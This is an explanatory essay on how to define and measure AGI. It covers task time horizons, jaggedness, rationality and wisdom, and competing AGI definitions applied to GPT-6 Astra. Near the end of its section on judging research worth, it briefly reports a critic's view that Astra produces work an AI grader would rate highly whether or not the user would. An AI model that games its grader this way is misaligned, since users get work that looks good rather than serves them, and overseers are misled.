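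Increasing task length by the same factor does not always increase the difficulty for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

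A time horizon also depends on the task distribution. A program that multiplies enormous numbers would have a horizon of years on a test of multiplication alone. METR (2026) wrote in January that updating its tasks had shown how important it is to define the distribution. Its tasks came mainly from research and software engineering.

Agents do much worse on less tidy work. OpenAI measured its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). They completed 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly three hours on such work, less than a tenth of a working week.

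In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds an even larger gap for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. The horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam derived these estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Some tasks that staff delegate may also be impossible, which would lower an agent's success rate at every task length. Even so, agents can clearly have a long horizon on tasks that a computer can check and a much shorter one on everyday research.

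### Jaggedness

Jaggedness means large differences in one system's ability across tasks that people find about equally hard. The term comes from Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2023 experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks in the experiment but worsened it on others that looked similar. Users have trouble predicting such failures because a small change in wording can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake.

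The METR update is recent evidence that jaggedness persists. Models did worse than people on its tasks that call for judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments. Models also had to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers assessed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff did not consider any of these designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, but either one implies that the models are weaker at designing tests than at coding. Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works best where a computer can check the answer.

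*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces jaggedness to particular missing abilities, including metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking, as when a student who gets a bad mark decides to work harder. In the paper's chess endgame example, the coding agent Claude Code seemed to lack metacognition even though it had tools and feedback. The paper grants that later models may handle that example, but its broader point is that AI fails in different ways from people. We expect someone who can do advanced mathematics to follow a simple argument, but that may not hold for a machine.

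*From AGI to ASI* leaves open whether jaggedness is a fundamental property of AI or results from comparing AI with people. The definition does involve such a comparison, because it ranks tasks by how hard they are for humans. If we ranked them by how hard they are for computers, people would look jagged. Most of us can recognise a friend's face at a glance but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in our heads. Jaggedness alone therefore shows only that the tasks a system finds hard differ from those people find hard.

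A program's performance can still be uneven when difficulty is not measured by how well people do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated their letter sequences using a measure related to Kolmogorov complexity, and the two arithmetic programs still failed at simple sequences while solving difficult ones. This counts against their generality. For most real work, however, nobody has a measure of difficulty that is independent of people.

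Gaps also count against generality if they affect many other tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. Being unable to write good limericks would hardly matter, but being unable to learn from experience would limit a system in almost every job.

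Suppose a job has ten steps, and all of them must succeed. A jagged system succeeds 99% of the time at nine steps and 20% of the time at the tenth, while an even system succeeds 90% of the time at every step. The jagged system has the higher average, 91% against 90%. But if the steps are independent, it finishes the job only 18% of the time, compared with 35% for the even system.

The order reverses if someone else can reliably do each system's weakest step. The jagged system's success rate then rises to 91%, and the even system's only to 39%. The helper could be a person or perhaps another model, since *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) suggests combining models with different strengths. A company might therefore get far more work out of the jagged system if it provided such a helper.

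## Intelligence, rationality, knowledge and wisdom

A system with a wide range of abilities could still believe things on poor evidence, lack facts it needs or give terrible advice. We usually attribute these faults to a lack of rationality, knowledge or wisdom, not of intelligence.

Intelligence, in the loose sense most definitions share, is the ability to learn and solve problems. Knowledge is the facts and skills a person or machine already has. Rationality is believing what the evidence supports and choosing what best serves one's goals. Wisdom is good judgment about what to do in difficult situations, especially when people's interests conflict and the outcome is uncertain.

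A clever child learns fast but knows little. A quiz champion may know a great deal and still be slow at unfamiliar puzzles. Arthur Conan Doyle was intelligent enough to invent Sherlock Holmes, but he believed in fairies. A swindler who works out the best way to rob pensioners is rational, given his goal, though nobody would call him wise. The person a whole family asks for advice may have only average intelligence and little schooling.

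Rationality has two parts. Epistemic rationality is holding beliefs that fit the evidence, and instrumental rationality is choosing means that serve one's goals, whatever they are. A smoker who knows the risks and wants above all to live to ninety is epistemically rational but instrumentally irrational. A boxer who feels certain of beating a much better opponent has a poorly supported belief, but it may help the boxer train hard and win.

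### Clever people who reason badly

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has long argued that IQ tests leave out rationality. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) gives the example of a bat and a ball that cost £1.10 together, with the bat costing £1 more than the ball. Asked how much the ball costs, many people say 10 pence, including large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard. The correct answer is 5 pence, because if the ball cost 10 pence, the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20.

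Another example is a virus that infects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of the people who don't have it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is it that they have the virus? The right answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%, because out of 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 of the other 999 will test positive by mistake. The most common answer is 95%.

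These errors have different causes. Anyone who can subtract can solve the first problem, so most people who get it wrong have failed to check the answer that came to mind. The second requires some knowledge of probability. Stanovich and West distinguish between two things that make people rational, their habits of thought and their knowledge. They add that some of what people learn, such as astrology, makes them less rational.

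Scores on many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlate with intelligence at only about 0.20 to 0.35, according to Stanovich and West, so intelligence accounts for roughly 4–12% of the variance in them. Some biases are almost unrelated to intelligence. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies that found no correlation for many of the best-known ones, including framing effects (choosing differently when the same outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost), the sunk-cost effect (persisting with something because one has already paid for it) and myside bias (judging evidence more kindly when it supports one's own opinion). Intelligence doesn't seem to help people notice their own biases either, though Stanovich told Orbiter, in *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, that this result comes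 from university students, whose ability varies less than the general population's. A narrower range of ability makes correlations smaller.

Stanovich and West found that cleverer people did avoid certain other errors more often, namely belief bias, which is judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable, and probability matching. Suppose a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, at random. Always guessing red is right 70% of the time, but many people match the probabilities by guessing red on only 70% of turns, which makes them right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

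How researchers present a task also affects its correlation with intelligence. In one problem, people read a description of Linda that makes her sound like a feminist activist. Most then rate "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Researchers find no correlation with intelligence when they show each person only one of the statements and compare groups. People who see both can notice the contradiction, and more intelligent people notice it more often. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) reports a later study that showed people both statements, in which success correlated at 0.39 with a standard reasoning test.

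Stanovich and West later built a full, 20-part test of rationality with Maggie Toplak. In a review of their book *The Rationality Quotient*, Ritchie (2017) pointed out that its own data undermine the claim that IQ tests ignore rationality. Total scores on the new test correlated at 0.695 with a short set of verbal ability tests, which therefore accounted for almost half of the variance. Ritchie also complained that the book makes no attempt to show that the rationality test predicts anything important that IQ doesn't already predict.

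The overall correlation can be high even though the separate ones are low. If 20 tests each correlate at 0.3 with intelligence and at 0.15 with one another, their total will correlate with intelligence at 6/√77, or about 0.68, because adding them up averages out what is specific to each test. So Ritchie is right that intelligent people are, on the whole, considerably more rational. But IQ is still a poor predictor of whether someone will make a particular mistake, such as spending more on a failing project because they have already spent a lot on it.

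Burgoyne and colleagues tested 331 people and used statistical methods to remove measurement error. Intelligence and rationality correlated at 0.54, well short of the 1 expected if they were the same thing. The rationality tests also had something in common that intelligence did not explain. However, this common factor came from three tests and mostly reflected reasoning about probability. The researchers had to leave out a fourth test, with problems like the one about the virus, because people who did better on everything else did worse on it. Like intelligence, rationality may not be a single ability.

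Part of the difference may be between what people can do and what they tend to do. In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich found that a short test of problems like the bat and ball predicted performance on other bias tasks better than measures of cognitive ability did. People taking an IQ test are told to think hard, but in ordinary life they have to realise for themselves that a question needs thought.

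### Fluid and crystallised ability

The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into fluid ability, which is the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallised ability, which consists of what a person has learned. In his theory, people develop crystallised ability by using fluid ability to learn. Fluid ability tends to peak in early adulthood and then decline, while crystallised abilities such as vocabulary and general knowledge hold up well or keep growing into old age.

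A problem tests fluid ability only if the test-taker has not already learned how to solve it, which is hard to guarantee for a language model trained on much of what people have written. Many websites print the bat-and-ball problem and its answer, so a model that answers "5 pence" may have memorized the answer without having to reject the intuitive but wrong answer of 10.

The distinction between knowledge and intelligence is blurred in language models, even for problems that are not in their training text. That text contains worked proofs, repair manuals and arguments as well as facts, and a model learns methods of reasoning from it through the same process by which it learns that Lima is the capital of Peru. Schooling also improves a person's reasoning, but people can reason about new problems before they have read anything.

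Games that nobody has written about come closest to testing a model's fluid ability. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar games and found that it needed no more moves than people did to work them out. This is good evidence that Astra can do more than recall answers, but the model could have learned how to explore a game from text about other games, so the result doesn't show that it has a fluid ability separate from its knowledge. Researchers could go further and set problems about an invented language or legal system, supplying every fact needed to solve them. If a model did much worse on these than on similar problems about French or English law, that would show that it depends heavily on what it already knows.

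### Knowing when not to answer

A model can have a lot of knowledge and still be bad at recognising the limits of that knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on difficult factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026 Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, which means it hardly ever guessed when it could not answer correctly.

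The hallucination rate is separate from a model's knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model on the leaderboard at the start of November. But its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46. It must therefore have got about 22% wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had less knowledge but a higher net score, 54, because it guessed less. Given its hallucination rate of 11%, it must have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly.

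A model can have a high hallucination rate and still be epistemically rational. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to every question, and is right to be. It should answer them all, and it will get 10% wrong. Its hallucination rate will be 100% because it never declined, although its beliefs fit the evidence perfectly. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0% even if it knew nothing. Argon's caution may also have led it to decline some questions that it could have answered. It was not among the top three on net score, which means that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

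Guessing can also be instrumentally rational. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, an answer with probability p of being right is worth 2p − 1 points on average, so a model should answer only if p is above one half. If wrong answers lose no points, it should always answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames scoring without penalties, which most tests use, for encouraging developers to build models that attempt everything. A model that guesses might therefore be overconfident, or it might estimate its uncertainty accurately and have learned to answer regardless. To find out which, researchers could ask it to give a probability for each answer and check whether the answers it rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time.

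### Theories of wisdom

Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin treated wisdom as expertise in what they called the "fundamental pragmatics of life". They asked people to think aloud about a problem, such as what to consider if a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Trained raters then marked the transcript from 1 to 7 on five criteria. Two were knowledge of the facts of human life and knowledge of ways to deal with its problems. The others were attention to a person's circumstances and stage of life, tolerance of different values, and recognition of uncertainty. Someone who only says that 15 is too young scores low. Someone might score higher by agreeing that it is usually a bad idea but asking whether the girl is dying or lives in a culture where marriage at that age is normal, though high scores are rare.

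In Robert Sternberg's balance theory (1998), wisdom depends on what people use their abilities for. A wise person uses knowledge to pursue a common good, and balances their own interests against those of other people and larger groups, in the short and long term. Sternberg proposed testing wisdom by giving people practical conflicts to resolve and having judges rate how well each solution balances the interests involved. The theory explains why the swindler is not wise, but the judges need a view of the common good, and reasonable people disagree about what that is.

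Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, studies how people reason about conflicts. He looks for intellectual humility, openness to other perspectives, an expectation that things may change and a search for compromise. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues asked Americans of different ages to discuss stories about social conflicts, and raters scored the answers without knowing who had given them. Older people reasoned more wisely on average, even though fluid ability declines with age. Grossmann and Ethan Kross later found that people reason more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own, and that the gap disappears if they think about their own case as an outsider would. Wisdom in this sense depends partly on the situation, so a person doesn't have a fixed amount of it.

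All three approaches mostly judge what people say about a problem. This is a weakness even with people, who can give excellent advice and then ignore it. It is a much greater one with language models, which have trained on vast amounts of thoughtful advice and can easily mention other perspectives and express uncertainty. A high score would show that a model can write a wise answer, but not that it would act wisely as an agent.

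In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), Samuel Johnson, Grossmann and colleagues argue that AI mainly lacks metacognition. Wise people know when a rule of thumb doesn't apply, when to ask someone else and when two pieces of advice conflict. Johnson and colleagues expect machines with such habits to cope better with unfamiliar situations, cooperate better and be safer. They also think it may be easier to give machines these strategies than to settle which values machines should have. But Sternberg's theory suggests a limit to this approach, because a swindler could also be humble about uncertainty and good at seeing the victim's point of view.

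### Judging what is worth doing

Research requires judgment about which projects are worth the time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them out of five, first alone and then after discussing them with another researcher. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and scored one at least two points higher than the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

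These models know far more of the research literature than any of the ten researchers, so the result is some evidence that knowledge doesn't guarantee judgment. But the test measures agreement with a small group of people, not whether a proposal would have led to good research. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points because there were so few pairs, so 60% might be no better than chance.

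Some of the errors came from misunderstanding the task. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did anyway. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies it did very badly on the other 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

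Models do much better when someone else has set the goal. *TasteVal* (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how efficiently they chose experiments to raise a score. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempt with less than half the computation. This is close to a test of instrumental rationality, since the score defines success and the model only has to find good means of raising it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had models propose their own research and compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields later published. The models often picked the same topics as the researchers but rarely the same approaches. When expert reviewers rated the work without knowing which proposals came from AI, the models' proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on likelihood of success.

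None of these tests measures wisdom as Sternberg or Grossmann understands it, because none involves a conflict between people's interests. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user would. This is one critic's impression, not a measurement, but the combination is recognisable. If training rewarded Astra for pleasing graders, its behaviour may be an effective way to please them, and it could become more effective still without giving any more weight to the user's interests.

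## What the main definitions of AGI pick out

Most definitions of AGI compare an AI system with people, but they differ in which people and which tasks they use. They also differ in how they classify a system that is far ahead of people on some tasks and far behind on others, as current systems are. Changing any of these choices can change whether the same system counts as AGI.

### Outperforming people at work

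OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". How a system thinks or learns doesn't matter under this definition, which suits an employer who mainly wants the work done. But whether a system qualifies can depend on whether we measure "most" by jobs or by wages. Suppose an AI outperformed people in every office job but no other jobs, and office jobs made up 40% of all jobs but earned 60% of all wages. The AI would meet the definition if we counted wages but not if we counted jobs.

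Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the charter to mean that for almost any job, you would rather hire an AI than a person. That is stricter than the charter's wording, because "most" only requires more than half. Todd thought the models of early 2026 clearly fell short.

GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge because OpenAI published no result for it on the most relevant test, GDPval, which is OpenAI's own test of professional tasks (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026). OpenAI did report 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but without human scores for comparison, we can't tell from these percentages whether Astra outperforms people.

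Success at separate tasks may also not mean that an AI can do a whole job. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved time off indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in the first four months. Many human shopkeepers lose money at first too, so a fair comparison would need a human baseline for whole jobs, which is much harder to collect than one for test questions.

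### Levels of performance

Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework rates a system's generality and performance separately instead of setting a single threshold. On its performance scale, as reproduced on the blog Zbigatron, a "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The framework classes Deep Blue as virtuoso narrow AI, AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI, and ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", the level below competent.

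The word "skilled" raises the standard a great deal. Most English-speaking adults know no Portuguese, so a program with a vocabulary of 50 words would translate it better than they do. To count as competent, the program would have to match the median person who has the skill. Todd defends this standard by arguing that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random.

According to Todd, the 2025 version of the framework still rated the best systems as emerging. People can therefore cite the framework to claim that AGI arrived with ChatGPT, since "emerging AGI" is a kind of AGI, or that AGI has not arrived, if they mean competent AGI.

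### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and 30 others, requires an AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses CHC theory's hierarchy of human abilities to choose ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. It leaves out physical skills and does not predict which jobs AI could automate.

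| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A score of 100% is supposed to mean AGI, but probably few well-educated adults would get one. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test what educated people frequently know, not the combined knowledge of all of them. But even if many people know each item on a long list, perhaps nobody knows them all.

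The total also depends on how we combine the domain scores. A system that scores 80 in all ten domains has an average of 80, and so does one that scores 100 in eight and 0 in the other two. The geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) and the minimum are both 80 for the first system and 0 for the second. The average is reasonable if something else can cover for a weak domain, and the minimum is reasonable if every job needs all ten.

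GPT-5 scores 57% on the ordinary average and 0 on the other two, because it has no points for memory storage. One reanalysis of the same data tried a compromise, using a family of averages:

M(p) = [(1/10) Σᵢ sᵢ^p]^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in domain i. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values of p give weak domains more influence. The reanalysis averaged the results over every p from −1 to 1, which put GPT-5 at about 24% and GPT-4 at about 7%.

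GPT-5's zero for memory storage accounts for most of its fall. If any domain score is zero, M(p) is zero for every p from −1 to 0, which is half the range, and can't exceed the ordinary average in the other half. This limited GPT-5's overall score to half of 57%, or about 29%. One point out of ten for memory storage would have raised its ordinary average from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean from 0 to 49%.

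An average that hides a failure to store new memories is misleading, because that failure is a serious weakness. But a rule this sensitive to the difference between zero and one point needs very accurate measurement of the weakest domain. For memory, the result also depends on whether a model's saved notes count, and *A Definition of AGI* expresses doubt that they do.

### Ten faculties and no score

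Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. For each one, evaluators would report the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. They would not combine these results into a total, so they would not have to choose how to average them.

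Deciding whether the system is an AGI still requires a rule for interpreting this profile. The paper describes three cases. A system below the human median in even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". One above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample in every faculty. In practice this works like taking the minimum score, because the weakest faculty determines which description applies.

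Most people would not meet the middle standard. Suppose people's scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and every pair correlates at 0.5, roughly as mental tests do. Only one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the figure would be about one in 1,000. A system that meets the standard would therefore have more even abilities than most of the people it is supposed to match. The standard suits the paper's main purpose, which is to find a system's weak points, but it is a high bar for "human-level".

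Nobody has to settle this question yet, because Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method only with hypothetical systems. They say that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many of the good benchmarks are public, so developers can train on them.

### Minimal AGI

Shane Legg has proposed a lower threshold. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he calls an agent a "minimal AGI" if it can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" would also cover rare human achievements, such as composing a symphony or developing a new scientific theory.

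Legg's test has two stages. The system first has to pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of how it works then spend months looking for a task on which it falls below human performance. Legg had said earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast that such a task might exist in theory, but that if people can't find it with some effort, the machine is an AGI "for all practical purposes".

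The second stage is a good idea because a developer can't train a model in advance for tasks that nobody has thought of yet. It is also stricter than some of Legg's other wording. Marcus's *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* quotes a post in which Legg asked only for better than typical human performance on "virtually all" the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. A system with a few known failures could meet that standard, but any one of those failures would end the search. Marcus complains that the post dramatically moved the goalposts from the definition he and Legg had publicly discussed a year earlier.

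Legg is also a director of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026. Its opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which sounds more like his full AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the essay also describes current systems as still failing at some basic tasks. That same month, Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

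### The case that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They admitted that these models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but pointed out that people have many flaws too, and thought a machine with none would be a superintelligence. Marcus replied within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), comparing the claim to earlier optimism about AI, such as Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

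Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader range of abilities. He also argues that models can use other programs for tasks they do poorly. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. That is compatible with calling it human-level, but he also thinks it lacks a creative spark.

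Four researchers at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a more detailed case in *Nature* in 2026. Their argument, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and a university article by Erika Johnson present it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, although none of them is perfect or can do everything.
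2. We judge whether people have it from their behaviour, and should judge machines in the same way.
3. The behaviour of current language models is at least as good as what we accept as evidence in people.
4. So current language models have general intelligence.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes in the comments at Daily Nous that the first premise is an assumption, and that the article sets aside the view that even human intelligence isn't general. This matters little if "general" just means "about as broad as human intelligence".

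The second premise is more controversial. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough lookup table could pass any typed test without being intelligent, as in Block's example. He adds that how something came about is relevant evidence. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but if they knew many people had worked hard on convincing fakes, they would be right to look more closely. Maudlin is right that a good answer from a machine is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a person. But most definitions of AGI in use are about what a system can do, so the lookup table would satisfy them.

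For the third premise, Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of evidence. The first is adequate conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the real humans for human. The second is expert work, such as achieving gold-medal results in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues think models have reached both tiers. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because few people achieve it.

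Chen and colleagues add that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. That is true, but human abilities tend to go together, while model abilities are more uneven, so we can infer less about an eleventh subject from a model's excellent results in ten than from a person's. The informal definition they start from requires "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and a list of impressive successes can't show that a model meets that requirement.

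Todd wrote in early 2026 that models were worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days, navigating simple websites, dealing with people trying to cheat them, and learning from experience over long periods. Part of this list is out of date. METR has now tested models that finish software tasks of about a working week, and OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Models are still weak at learning from long experience.

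Other replies concern what Chen and colleagues leave out of general intelligence. They argue that it does not require a body, because we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that requiring AI to have one reflects an "anthropocentric bias". Daniel Story points out that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes tasks that involve controlling a body. He is right about the inconsistency, but they could remove it by restricting the definition to tasks that need no body, as *A Definition of AGI* does.

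They also compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions accurately but started nothing on its own. Will Conner replies that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations. They also say that slow learning does not rule out general intelligence, because a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed a single year. Elisa Freschi thinks the gap between what a child hears and what a model reads is too large for the chess comparison to hold. Chollet would reject the comparison for a different reason, since he defines intelligence by how efficiently someone learns.

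### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared it with many proposed tests for AGI and stated that no generally accepted test exists. Astra had no direct results on some of the tests. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain, the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

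It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it.

The table applies the definitions to Astra and includes some later evidence. It also includes a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, who agreed that doing at least eight of ten listed tasks would be strong evidence that an AI is general. The last column shows whether disagreement with the verdict would mainly be about facts or about words.

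| Definition | Is Astra an AGI? | Main evidence | In dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | They accepted much weaker models in 2023 | Words |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | They accepted the models of early 2026 | Mostly words |
| Levels of AGI: emerging | Yes | ChatGPT already had this rating | Words |
| Levels of AGI: competent | Not established | No comparison with skilled adults over a wide range of tasks | Facts |
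| OpenAI's charter | Not established | No GDPval result; OpenAI's agents finish under half of research tasks that take two to four hours | Both |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Probably not | No published score, but memory storage is probably still weak | Both |
| Burnell and colleagues | Unknown | No published profile | Facts |
| Legg's minimal AGI | No, according to Legg | He called such claims premature in September | Facts |
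| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | Not established | Up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize does not treat as proof | Facts |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | No, as of early September | Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them | Facts |

The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus's remark about the ten tasks. The remark came just after Astra's release, so it describes earlier systems better than Astra.

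### Facts and words

One way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to imagine that everyone has seen Astra's results on every possible test. Agüera y Arcas and Legg would then have no facts left to argue about, but could still disagree about whether breadth at a low level of ability is enough for AGI. The same goes for Maudlin and Chen on whether a system's inner workings matter, and for Conner's point about goals.

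Other disputes would end. Whether Astra does as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks is a factual question once someone has listed the tasks. Another factual question is whether models already have enough "raw" intelligence for AGI and only lack the right software around them. Todd doubted it because some of their failures looked like gaps in skill. On ARC-AGI-3, a harness with better memory closed nearly all of Astra's remaining gap, but nobody has shown that a better harness would do the same for running a shop.

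People have different thresholds in mind for AGI, so a system could satisfy most of the definitions in the table and people would still argue about the rest. Huxiu argues that the dispute would have ended if AI had really crossed the threshold, but this assumes that everyone means the same threshold.

Forrester concluded in September that AGI had arrived but was "just barely competent", while Legg thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived. If Forrester only means that Astra is broad and somewhat unreliable, Legg could agree with that description and object only to the term "AGI". But if Forrester is using "competent" as DeepMind's framework does, it is claiming that Astra matches the median skilled adult, and it would need a comparison with skilled adults to support that.

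## Whether the term AGI should be kept

People who mean different things by "AGI" could keep it as a loose term, agree on a precise meaning, stop treating AGI as a goal, or use other words. The best choice depends on what they need the term for and on whether the abilities it covers occur together in machines as they do in people.

The meaning of AGI has already changed to suit what machines can do, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) explained in a survey for *Science*. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting that within eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Robots turned out to be bad at physical work such as folding laundry, and researchers narrowed the definition to "cognitive tasks". Under that definition, a machine that can't grease a car can count as an AGI. Mitchell also found that many AI researchers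 think of intelligence as one agent's power to achieve a goal, while most people who study human and animal minds think of it as a mixture of general and specialised abilities. She expected long-term research, rather than lawsuits or media debates, to settle what AGI means.

### Keeping it vague

A vague term can be useful. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, compares AGI to a cloud, which is easy to point at from far away. When AI programs could only do things like filter spam or read postcodes, people could say "AGI" and be understood to mean something far more capable. It hardly mattered whether that meant the level of an average adult or of the best expert, because machines were nowhere near either.

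Toner thinks the best AI systems now meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, because their abilities have improved unevenly. If machines had improved evenly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a PhD graduate, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. She believes the term had stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

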